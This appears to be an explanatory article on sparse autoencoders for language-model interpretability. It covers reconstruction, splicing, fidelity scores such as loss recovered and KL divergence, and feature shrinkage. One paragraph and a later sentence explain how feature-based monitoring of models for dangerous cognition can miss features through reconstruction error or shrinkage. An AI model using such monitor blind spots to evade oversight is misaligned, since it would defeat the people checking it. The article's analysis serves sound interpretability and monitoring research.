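# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction as a measure of how much of a network's function has been recovered

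## What does a sparse autoencoder reconstruct, and what could the result show?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network, approximately, as a sum of a few learned components called features. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. To evaluate the reconstruction, they commonly substitute it for the original activity and measure how well the larger network still predicts text. Whether the result measures the share of the network's function that the SAE has recovered depends on what the SAE reconstructs and what "recovered" means.

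### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list for one token at one point in the network. It is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, called its norm.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of a residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers, which move information from one token's vector to another's, alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, ordinary banks of artificial neurons), which work on each token's vector separately. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier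 layers, and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

Interpreting such a network by asking what each neuron responds to often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One hypothesised cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) sets out to address superposition.

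A vector can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two concepts and a single number. The network adds 1 to the number when the first concept is present and subtracts 1 when the second is. A later stage recovers the first concept by keeping only positive values, and recovers the second by flipping the sign and then doing the same. The scheme fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel and the number is the same as when neither is. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, this happens on one token in ten thousand. The scheme therefore depends on the concepts being rare. It also depends on discarding negative values, because a purely linear readout leaves half of each concept's variance unexplained,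 however rare the concepts are.

If networks do store concepts this way, we should look for directions, and expect them to outnumber the dimensions, with only a few in use on any given token. Bricken and colleagues looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAE they studied most closely has 4,096 features, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed it.

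### The autoencoder and its training loss

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard SAE as two equations. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which is how a feature comes to be off. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results:

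x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, x̂ is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. If no feature is active, the reconstruction is just b_dec. Training adjusts the weights and biases over a large collection of activations, 8 billion of them in the work of Bricken and colleagues, so as to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Ideally, one would penalise the number of active features (L0 is its average over tokens), but a count changes in whole steps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The L1 penalty does have a slope, but it also causes shrinkage, which means it lowers the strengths even of features that ought to be on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues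 also hold every feature direction at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same encoder equation and the same kind of penalty.

A three-dimensional example is small enough to work by hand. The activation is x = (2, 3, 6), which has length √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. The SAE has four features, one more than the number of dimensions. To simplify the arithmetic, b_dec is zero and each encoder row equals its feature's direction.

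| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Encoder bias | Sum | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Features 2 and 3 are active, and the decoder returns 3 × (0, 1, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 3, 4). The error is (2, 0, 2), with a squared length of 8, because feature 1 was inactive and feature 3 had a strength of 4 instead of 6. Strengths of 2, 3 and 6 on the first three features would have given an exact copy, but they would have raised the penalty from 7λ to 11λ. The total loss is 8 + 7λ for the inexact copy and 11λ for the exact one, so the inexact copy has the lower loss whenever λ is above 2. Even a well-trained SAE will therefore have some reconstruction error, because the objective trades accuracy for a smaller penalty. A TopK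 autoencoder drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs on each token, so with k = 2 and no biases it would return (0, 3, 6) here.

### Splicing

The size of a reconstruction error does not determine how much it affects the rest of the network. Suppose the reconstruction changes the first number of an activation from 2 to 0 but keeps the second at 3. A later layer that responds only to the second number is unaffected, but one that responds only to the first receives the wrong input. The training loss does not capture this difference because it is calculated from activations alone, without regard to how the rest of the network uses them.

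Splicing brings the rest of the network in. Artificial networks lend themselves to it, since researchers can, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, record every neuron and also silence or stimulate it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run a text through the untouched network and record the probabilities that it assigns to each next token.
2. Run the same text again and halt at the chosen place, for instance the residual stream after the tenth layer.
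3. Pass the activation of each token through the SAE.
4. Overwrite each activation with its reconstruction.
5. Let the remaining layers run as they are.
6. Compare the new predictions with the old ones.

The effect of substituting the reconstruction depends heavily on where the SAE is placed. At the output of a single MLP layer, the reconstruction replaces one term of the running sum and leaves the rest unchanged. In the residual stream, it replaces the sum itself, so everything the earlier layers have contributed to a token's vector must pass through the SAE.

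In such a run, the SAE only copies an activation. The network's original early layers compute that activation, and its original late layers compute the output from the copy. Passing every activation on unchanged would give a perfect result but teach us nothing about the network. A good result is interesting only because the SAE has to make its copy from a few active features.

### Recompilation and norm preservation

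Elhage and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled binary, the machine code that a computer runs, back into readable source code. Recompilation goes the other way and builds a working network, or part of one, from the extracted features or programs. Splicing in a single SAE is the mildest form, since nearly all of the network that runs is still the original. More ambitious versions replace whole layers with sparse parts such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input.

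A replacement is norm-preserving if every vector it puts into the network has the same length as the vector it replaces. In the worked example, the original has length 7 and the reconstruction has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Multiplying the reconstruction by 7/5 gives (0, 4.2, 5.6), which has length 7 but still points in the wrong direction. The first number is still zero, and the second, which had been correct, is now too large.

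"Norm-preserving recompilation" is not a standard term. It combines two operations that an engineer can do separately. One can build a working replacement whose vectors are all too short, or restore a vector's length without building a replacement.

### Activation, behaviour, mechanism

If a spliced network predicts text almost as well as the original, a researcher who says that the SAE has "recovered" something might be making a claim about the activation, the behaviour, or the mechanism.

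The activation claim is that x̂ is close to x. One can check this without running the later layers. Even if the claim is true, the features may not be the right ones, because different combinations of features can add up to the same vector. In the worked example, strengths of 2, 3, 6 and 0 on the four features give exactly (2, 3, 6), and so do strengths of 1.4, 3.8, 6 and 1. For this reason, Shi and colleagues, who sort claims about features into six levels by the evidence each needs, treat identifying the directions as a separate claim.

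The behaviour claim is that the network gives the same outputs when the copy replaces the original activation. Shi and colleagues call this functional substitution. An exact copy guarantees the same outputs, but an approximate copy can change them, as in the example of the layer that received 0 instead of 2. Even a poor copy can preserve the outputs if the later layers ignore the part that is missing.

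The mechanism claim is that the features and the connections between them are the steps by which the original network gets from input to output. For what Shi and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, an account must predict what would happen inside the network and at its output under changes that were not used to construct the account. They state explicitly that a substitute can preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing its computation.

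Sorting a list shows why. Take the numbers 3, 1, 4, 2. One program uses selection sort, which swaps the smallest number into first place and then repeats this with the rest of the list. The list becomes 1, 3, 4, 2, then 1, 2, 4, 3, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Another program uses merge sort, which cuts the list in half, sorts the halves into 1, 3 and 2, 4, and merges them into 1, 2, 3, 4. The two programs produce the same output for every list of plain numbers, so testing more such lists can't distinguish them. But someone who mistook the merge sort for a selection sort would be wrong about the state of the list halfway through. They also couldn't explain why disabling the merging step leaves two sorted halves, because selection sort has no such step.

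The difference between the algorithms can change the output on other kinds of input. Suppose both programs sort a list of people by age: Anna (40), Ben (40), Carl (30). Selection sort swaps Carl with Anna, giving Carl, Ben, Anna. Merge sort in its usual form keeps people of equal age in their original order, giving Carl, Anna, Ben. A tester who had tried only plain numbers would have seen the programs agree every time, and would wrongly predict that they agree here too.

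Neural networks can learn unexpected methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might solve such problems with simple carries, but the transformer had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent functions as sums of waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, and the transformer's correct answers alone would not have revealed it.

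An SAE is in a weaker position than either sorting program because it contains no procedure for the task. Sharkey and colleagues point out that sparse dictionaries decompose the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves consist of the weights, the nonlinearities and the rest of the architecture. In the sorting case, the SAE would be a good shorthand for the half-sorted list. That shorthand may help someone guess which program is running, but they would need separate evidence to confirm the guess.

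Bricken and colleagues give some evidence of this kind for individual features. They warn that because an SAE learns only from activations, it could in theory pick up structure in the training text that is irrelevant to the network's function. So they subtracted the Arabic-script feature's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the network. Its predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. This links one feature to one effect on the output, which an overall splicing result cannot do.

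The distinction matters to anyone who checks a model by reading its features. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition, and Sharkey and colleagues include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. A reviewer who clears a model because a worrying feature stayed off assumes that the network uses that feature for what its label suggests, and that the reconstruction error contains nothing relevant. Good predictions on ordinary text after splicing do not establish either assumption. In the worked example, a monitor on feature 1 would show zero for an activation that has 2 units along that feature's direction. If few of the test texts depend on that direction, the spliced network will predict them about as well as before, so the test will not alert the reviewer to the error.

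## How is recovery scored, and what does 98 per cent mean?

Researchers usually sum up a reconstruction in one or two numbers. Some scores compare the reconstruction x̂ with the original activation x and go no further. Others splice x̂ into the network and compare its predictions with the normal ones. These six are in common use:

| Score | Formula | Runs the network? | Value for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
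| Mean squared error (MSE) | average of ‖x − x̂‖² over tokens | No | 0 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | sum of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ sum of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation | No | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | (x · x̂) ÷ (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖), averaged over tokens | No | 1 |
| Increase in loss | L_spliced − L_normal | Yes | 0 |
| Loss recovered | (L_ablated − L_spliced) ÷ (L_ablated − L_normal) | Yes | 100% |
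| KL divergence | sum of P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t)) over all possible next tokens t, averaged over positions | Yes | 0 |

L is the network's loss at predicting text. P and Q are the probabilities that the normal and the spliced network assign to the next token.

### Scores that look only at activations

In the earlier worked example, the activation was (2, 3, 6) and the reconstruction was (0, 3, 4), giving a squared error of 8. This error means little on its own because it depends on the length of the activations. If every vector were ten times longer, the same relative mistake would give an error of 800. In *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that activation lengths differ by several orders of magnitude between places in a network.

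The FVU corrects for scale by dividing the SAE's squared error by that of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. If the mean is (0, 1, 2), the baseline's squared error on this token is 4 + 4 + 16 = 24, so the ratio is 8/24, or one third. (The real FVU sums both errors over all tokens before dividing.) Many papers report one minus the FVU and call it variance explained or R². A few very large activations can dominate either measure.

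Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors. Here it is 33 ÷ (7 × 5) = 0.943. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length of 7 reduces the squared error from 8 to 5.6 but doesn't change the cosine. Cosine similarity therefore can't detect a reconstruction that is too short.

None of these three scores depends on what later layers do with the activation, so SAEs with similar scores can raise the network's loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The FVU was roughly the same at all three, but splicing raised the loss consistently more in the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because one layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the input to later layers.

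How much an SAE damages the network's predictions at a given MSE also depends on the kind of SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with 128 features active per token. TopK autoencoders did less damage than the others at the same MSE.

### Scores that run the network

The usual measure of a language model's predictions is cross-entropy loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0.

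Take a network with a normal loss of 3.0 and a spliced loss of 3.2 (the numbers are invented). The increase is 0.2, which means that the probability of the right token has dropped by about 18% on a typical token, from 5.0% to 4.1%. Is that a lot? To put it on a scale, loss recovered compares it with the damage from destroying the activation altogether, which researchers call ablation. They do this in two ways:

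- In zero ablation, they overwrite the activation with zeros. Suppose the loss then rises to 11.0.
- In mean ablation, they overwrite it with the average activation over many texts. Suppose the loss then rises to 6.0.

The SAE recovers (11.0 − 3.2) ÷ (11.0 − 3.0) = 97.5% of the loss when measured against zero ablation, and (6.0 − 3.2) ÷ (6.0 − 3.0) = 93.3% when measured against mean ablation. The SAE, the text and the 0.2 increase in loss are the same in both calculations, so the scores differ only because each ablation sets a different loss as 0% recovery.

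The zero-ablation figure looks better because that baseline is so bad. A network that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the ablated network in the example does slightly worse than random guessing. A score of 97.5% against this baseline shows that the spliced network performs much more like the original than like the ablated one, which is a low bar for an SAE meant to explain the network in detail. Mean ablation is a stricter baseline because it keeps what all activations have in common and removes only what distinguishes one token from another. It also suits the FVU, since neither gives credit for predicting the mean.

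Zero ablation is nevertheless a common choice. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of standard tests for SAEs, uses it to define loss recovered. Other scores don't use ablation. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the increase in loss by the normal loss and subtracts the result from one, with a warning that this is not the usual "loss recovered". In the example, this gives 1 − 0.2/3.0 = 93.3%. The invented numbers happen to make this equal to the mean-ablation score, but the two formulas agree only when ablation exactly doubles the loss.

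Percentages also mislead when we compare places within one network. Suppose that ablating the output of one MLP layer raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.25, because the rest of the residual stream is left intact, and that splicing in an SAE at that layer gives 3.05. This SAE has recovered 80% of the loss. The residual-stream SAE above scored 97.5% against zero ablation, even though it raised the loss by four times as much. Lieberum and colleagues note that mean ablation, too, has a far larger effect on the residual stream than on a single layer. A high percentage in the residual stream may therefore be due more to a large denominator than to a good SAE.

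### GPT-4: 98.2% of the loss, 10% of the compute

In the best-known case, from 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. When they spliced the SAE in, it recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. They gave this figure only in a footnote, "for completeness", because zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction can score well. In the main text they reported that the spliced GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

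The conversion relies on scaling laws, the regular curves along which a language model's loss falls as its developers spend more compute on training. It takes three steps:

1. Train a series of models in the same way with different amounts of compute, and fit a curve to their losses.
2. Splice the SAE into the large model and measure the loss.
3. Find the point on the curve with that loss, and divide the compute at that point by what the large model actually used.

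For the invented network, let the curve be L = 2.0 + C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute as a fraction of what the network used. At C = 1 the loss is 3.0, as it should be. The loss is 3.2 when C^(−0.05) = 1.2, which gives C = 0.026. An SAE that recovers 97.5% of the loss therefore makes the network perform like one trained with 2.6% of the compute. A model with 10% of the compute would have a loss of 3.12 on this curve, which corresponds to 98.5% recovered. The two numbers for GPT-4 are therefore compatible, because they describe the same damage on very different scales.

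Compute is a familiar unit. Developers pay a great deal for small reductions in loss, which look minor on a scale that starts at blind guessing. Compute also makes it easier to compare strong and weak models, where the raw increase in loss can mislead. On the invented curve, a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 removes more than 97% of a network's effective compute, while a rise from 5.0 to 5.2 removes just under three quarters of a weaker network's.

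But the conversion depends on the curve. In the formula above, 2.0 is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute went into training. If the floor were 1.0 and the curve L = 1.0 + 2 × C^(−0.05), the normal loss would still be 3.0, but a spliced loss of 3.2 would correspond to 15% of the compute instead of 2.6%. A researcher needs good measurements from comparable models to tell such curves apart. Gao and colleagues had access to a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Researchers outside the organization that trained a model often have no such series and must use a curve fitted to other models.

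The conversion also treats two networks with the same average loss as equally good, although they may fail in different places. A model trained with less compute has learned less, whereas a spliced GPT-4 still has all of GPT-4's weights but lacks whatever the SAE left out of one activation. The missing part might be a few rare but important features or a little of everything, and we can't determine which from the loss. Gao and colleagues also used contexts of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, so their score provides little evidence about how the SAE affects predictions that depend on a much longer text.

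For the same reasons, neither the 10% nor the 98.2% is a share of GPT-4's function. Returns to compute diminish steeply, so near the top of the scale a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. On the first invented curve, a model with half the compute has a loss only 0.035 above normal. I would trust the compute figure over the percentage as a sign of how much the splice reduces predictive quality, but neither is a count of features or mechanisms.

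### Should the score compare losses or whole distributions?

Every score based on loss depends only on the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, argues that this is not enough, because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens. He therefore prefers KL divergence, and gives a counterexample in which the two networks assign the same probability to the correct token but different probabilities to every other token.

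For example, the normal network might give the right token a probability of 20%, wrong token A 70% and wrong token B 10%, while the spliced network gives them 20%, 10% and 70%. The loss is 1.61 in both cases, so the increase is zero and loss recovered is 100%. Yet the most likely token has changed from A to B, and the KL divergence is large, at 0.7 × ln 7 − 0.1 × ln 7 = 1.17.

Averaging hides changes as well. If splicing halves the probability of the right token in one place and doubles it in another, the two effects on the loss cancel. KL divergence is never negative, so its changes cannot cancel in this way. (The loss can even fall after splicing, which gives a score above 100%.)

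The two measures are more closely related than the example suggests. KL divergence equals the expected increase in loss on text drawn from the original network's predictions. In the example, the original network would pick A 70% of the time, and the spliced network is bad at predicting A. Choosing a measure therefore partly means choosing whether to test the spliced network against what people wrote, using loss, or against what the original network would have written, using KL divergence.

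A commenter on Gurnee's post doubted that an SAE should have to be so faithful, because some differences between the normal and spliced networks' probabilities may be noise that nobody needs to explain. The commenter argued that if the normal network gives the right token a much higher probability than the spliced one does, the SAE has probably missed something interesting that the network does. A shift among other tokens is weaker evidence of this. But the commenter was torn, since we might also want to explain cases where a model is confidently wrong and the SAE changes how it is wrong.

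Gurnee replied that KL divergence is already insensitive to most of the noise, because it weights each token by the probability that the normal network gave it. If a token's probability rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, its own term in the sum is only about −0.0002. He agreed that good baselines are needed to establish how much divergence counts as noise.

Gurnee has the better case on how to measure how much of a network's function an SAE has recovered, because a network's mistakes are part of its function. A score that ignores which false answer a model gives would be of little use to someone studying why it gives false answers. Loss remains useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how much the splice reduces predictive skill.

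In practice the choice may not change the ranking of similar SAEs. Gao and colleagues measured both and found that each followed MSE along a smooth curve when they varied only the autoencoder's size and held L0 fixed. This relationship could fail when they changed the number of active features after training.

KL divergence can also serve as a training target. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to the earlier Google collection, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train their SAEs on squared error and then fine-tune a few on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence. This should favour features that matter to the network's predictions, but it also makes a low KL divergence weaker evidence of recovery for those SAEs, because they were trained to reduce it.

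### What the released collections report

Researchers now publish SAEs in large sets that others can download. One might hope to line up their scores and see which is best, but the sets differ in what they measure:

| Collection | Where | L0 | Activation score | Network score and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, Gemma 3 | every layer; residual stream, MLP and attention outputs | targets of 10 and 100 (10, 50 and 150 at four chosen layers) | FVU | increase in loss, with no ablation baseline |
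| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | every layer; the same three kinds of place | 80 and 160 (80 only for the 4B model) | variance explained | "delta LM loss", with no stated formula or baseline |
| *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* | layer 8 | 1,151 | variance explained: 0.972 | none given with this score |

The fidelity results for the first two sets appear as plots. McDougall and colleagues show the trade-off for residual-stream SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where fidelity improves with SAE width and L0. As in the first Gemma Scope, FVU was similar in all three kinds of place, but loss consistently increased more in the residual stream.

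He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different ordering on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, where SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs recovered more of the network's performance than SAEs on attention outputs. They suggest that attention outputs depend more on context, so errors there do more harm. But they call their score "delta LM loss", a name the Gemma papers use for the plain increase in loss, and describe it as the extent to which splicing recovers the original performance. If they divided by the damage from ablation, the large denominator would have raised the residual stream's score, as in the MLP example above. The models and the exact position of the attention SAEs also differ, so the two results need not conflict.

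Their results confirm that activation scores and network scores can diverge. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained but generally recovered more performance. Recovery was good in the first two layers, dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero) and then improved again with depth. On the 4-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explained notably less variance than the others, yet MLP SAEs still recovered more performance than attention SAEs. An average over layers, or a score from one well-chosen layer, would hide these differences.

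The score of 0.972 from the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* shows why a score should be reported with its L0. Each activation at that layer has 1,536 numbers, and the SAE uses an average of 1,151 features per token to describe it. That is about three quarters as many features as numbers, so the description is only a little simpler than the original.

A low L0 doesn't guarantee a good SAE either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature if it had a feature for each possible activation. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. They advise researchers to train each new kind of SAE at several values of L0 between 20 and 200 and compare it with others across that range.

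Even with the same formula, layer and L0, two papers may have scored different tokens. McDougall and colleagues use 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and leave out the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends, while Gao and colleagues use sequences of 64 tokens. Language models tend to predict better later in a text, so the normal loss depends on sequence length. Papers also prepare the data differently. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before they compute the error, which gives each token equal weight. The Gemma teams divide all activations by the same number, so longer ones still count for more. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), another collection of SAEs for Qwen models, with 50 or 100 active features per token, describes filtering out extremely long activations during training. A test that applied the same filter would leave those tokens out of the SAE's score.

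Papers could remove much of the difficulty by reporting the normal, spliced, zero-ablated and mean-ablated losses, along with the layer, L0 and set of texts used. Readers could then calculate the increase in loss and both versions of loss recovered. They can't do this from "98%" alone, because the size of the missing 2% depends on how much ablation raises the loss. It is 0.16 if ablation raises the loss by 8.0, and 0.06 if ablation raises it by 3.0.

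## Why are reconstructions too short, and how can their length be restored?

In the worked example, the SAE turned an activation of length 7 into a reconstruction of length 5. Real SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also tend to return vectors that are too short, because the penalty lowers the strengths of the features and because a reconstruction that points in a slightly wrong direction has a smaller squared error if it is also shorter. Researchers can remove the first cause by changing how they train the SAE, but the second remains in any imperfect SAE that minimises squared error. Researchers can also stretch each reconstruction to the length of the original activation, but that length then comes from the activation rather than from the features.

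### What the penalty takes from each feature

Take a single feature with true strength x, and let f be the strength that the SAE gives it. When the feature is present, the training loss is

(x − f)² + λf

The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = x − λ/2

The SAE therefore gives a strength that is too low by λ/2, or zero if the true strength x is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, which is 20% too low, and a strength of 4 becomes 3.8, which is 5% too low. In the first case, the correct strength of 1 would give a total loss of 0.4, all from the penalty. A strength of 0.8 gives a smaller total of 0.36, with 0.32 from the penalty and 0.04 from the squared error.

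A monitoring alarm that goes off when a feature's measured strength exceeds 0.9 will miss a feature whose true strength is 1 if shrinkage lowers the measurement to 0.9 or less.

Shrinkage also changes the vector's direction, because weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular features with strengths 1 and 4. The SAE returns 0.8 and 3.8, so the length drops from 4.12 to 3.88 and the direction moves slightly towards the stronger feature. Multiplying the result by 1.06 restores the length but gives strengths of 0.85 and 4.03, one still too low and the other too high. The fraction of length lost also depends on the number of features. An activation of length 4 loses 5% of its length if it consists of one feature, but 20% if it consists of sixteen perpendicular features of strength 1.

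### Why a wrong direction also makes the best vector shorter

Now suppose there is no penalty, but the reconstruction points slightly off. Let the activation have length 1, and let the cosine between it and the reconstruction be 0.9. If the reconstruction has length a, the squared error is

1 − 2 × 0.9 × a + a²

The error is smallest at a = 0.9, where it equals 0.19. Restoring the length to 1 raises it to 0.20. In general, the length that minimizes the error is the original length multiplied by the cosine. Restoring the full length then adds (1 − cosine)² to the error, as a fraction of the activation's squared length. This increase is very small when the direction is nearly right, but at a cosine of 0.5 the error rises from 0.75 to 1.

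In the worked example, the cosine was 0.943, so the same calculation gives a best length of 6.6 for the reconstruction's direction. Of the 2 units missing from the reconstruction's length, 0.4 are due to its direction and 1.6 to strengths that were too low.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in their paper on gated SAEs that an SAE can return short vectors without any shrinkage. If multiplying all its reconstructions by the same number can't reduce the mean squared error, their mean squared length equals that of the activations minus that error. When the error is 20% of the activations' mean squared length, the reconstructions are about 11% too short, so a shortfall of that size doesn't by itself show that the penalty shortened them.

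### Separating the two causes

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias, γ. They look for the one number by which dividing all the reconstructions makes the squared error smallest, and the solution is

γ = mean of ‖x̂‖² ÷ mean of (x̂ · x)

A γ of 1 means that stretching every reconstruction by the same factor would not help, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. In the worked example, γ is 25/33, or 0.76, so the best stretch is by a factor of 1.32, which again gives a length of 6.6. For a single token, the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the original's is γ times the cosine of the angle between them (here 0.76 × 0.94 = 0.71). This ratio therefore combines shrinkage with error in direction, while γ excludes the effect of direction.

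The first published version of the formula was wrong. Sam Marks, whom the paper thanks for finding the error, tested it on a simple case in which an activation of 1 is reconstructed as 1/2, and got 0.58 instead of 0.5. He also worried that the usual measures of shrinkage might be detecting imperfect directions instead, because when two vectors of equal length point in different directions, shrinking either one brings it closer to the other. One of the paper's authors replied that this was why they had defined γ rather than just comparing lengths, and that he expected even gated SAEs to return vectors shorter than the originals.

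γ isolates shrinkage only if it is computed by scaling the reconstruction to fit the activation. The reconstruction of length 6.6 already has the best length for its direction, so γ should be 1, and this method gives that value. Scaling the activation to fit the reconstruction gives 0.89, which looks like shrinkage but comes only from the angle between the two vectors. The original formula was later corrected to scale the reconstruction. The reported results hardly changed, because the error in the old formula vanishes as γ approaches 1. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) adopted the corrected measure for SAEs trained on medical text.

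I think γ is the better test for shrinkage, but it is one average over all features and tokens. In the two-feature example, strengths of 0.85 and 4.03 also give γ = 1, although both are wrong.

### Correcting the strengths after training

Wright and Sharkey, who drew attention to shrinkage in SAEs in 2024, tried to repair SAEs that they had already trained. They worked with Pythia-70m, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. For each of its six layers, they had trained an SAE with 2,048 features and an L1 penalty. They then froze the encoder, gave each feature its own scaling factor, and trained these factors and the decoder without the penalty. L0 stayed the same because the encoder alone determines which features are active.

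The table gives their measurements before and after this fine-tuning. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Layer | Reconstruction length ÷ original length | Mean squared error | Perplexity after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.0159 → 0.0154 | 93.8 → 78.8 |
| 2 | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.0270 → 0.0257 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.0431 → 0.0379 | 85.3 → 75.2 |
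| 4 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.0507 → 0.0454 | 85.1 → 75.7 |
| 5 | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.0645 → 0.0582 | 67.6 → 61.8 |
| 6 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.1167 → 0.1024 | 73.2 → 61.3 |

On average, fine-tuning removed 9% of the squared error and 24% of the increase in perplexity caused by splicing. Training only the scaling factors, with the decoder also frozen, removed 6% and 16%. When Wright and Sharkey trained the encoder as well, the SAEs used far more features per token, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code.

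In layers 2 to 5, the reconstructions were still 5 to 8% too short after fine-tuning. Wright and Sharkey suggest that this may be due to missing features and other errors that the decoder can't repair. Some shortfall follows from the geometric argument, because training without a penalty should bring γ close to 1 but can't bring the length ratio to 1 while the directions are wrong. Average length also doesn't fully show how much fine-tuning improves the reconstructions. In layer 6, they were already the right length on average, yet fine-tuning cut their squared error by 12%, more than in layer 1, where the length improved most.

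Wright and Sharkey also tested the formula f = x − λ/2. It correctly predicted that weaker features need a larger multiplier to restore them. It also predicted that a feature's frequency makes no difference, because a rare feature contributes less to both the penalty and the error. But frequent features needed larger multipliers than rare ones, even with strength controlled for. The formula is derived for a single feature, so it doesn't account for the overlap between real features.

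### Training without the bias

Repairing the strengths afterwards leaves the features themselves much as the penalty shaped them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore changed the encoder. In a standard SAE, one calculation decides both whether a feature is active and how strong it is, so the penalty affects both. A gated SAE splits these jobs:

strength = (1 if the gate's value is above zero, otherwise 0) × ReLU(separate estimate of the magnitude)

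The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. It can lower the gate's value from 3 to 2 without changing the feature's strength, because only the sign of that value matters. However, an on-off switch provides no gradient for training the gate, so the training loss also rewards gate values that would themselves produce a good reconstruction through a frozen copy of the decoder. The copy is frozen so that the penalty doesn't distort the real decoder.

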